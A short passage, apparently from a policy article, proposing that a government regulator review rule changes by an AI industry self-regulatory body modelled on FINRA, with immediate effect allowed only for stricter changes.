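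A regulator could avoid both problems by approving each new edition before it took legal effect. The body might have to publish every change with its reasons, and the regulator might have 60 days to accept or reject it. An urgent change that made the rules stricter, such as a new test after a serious incident, could apply immediately and be reviewed afterward, but a change that loosened the rules would have to wait for approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission already does a similar review of rule changes at FINRA, which the AI companies chose as their model, but the version they reportedly plan to launch does not include one.
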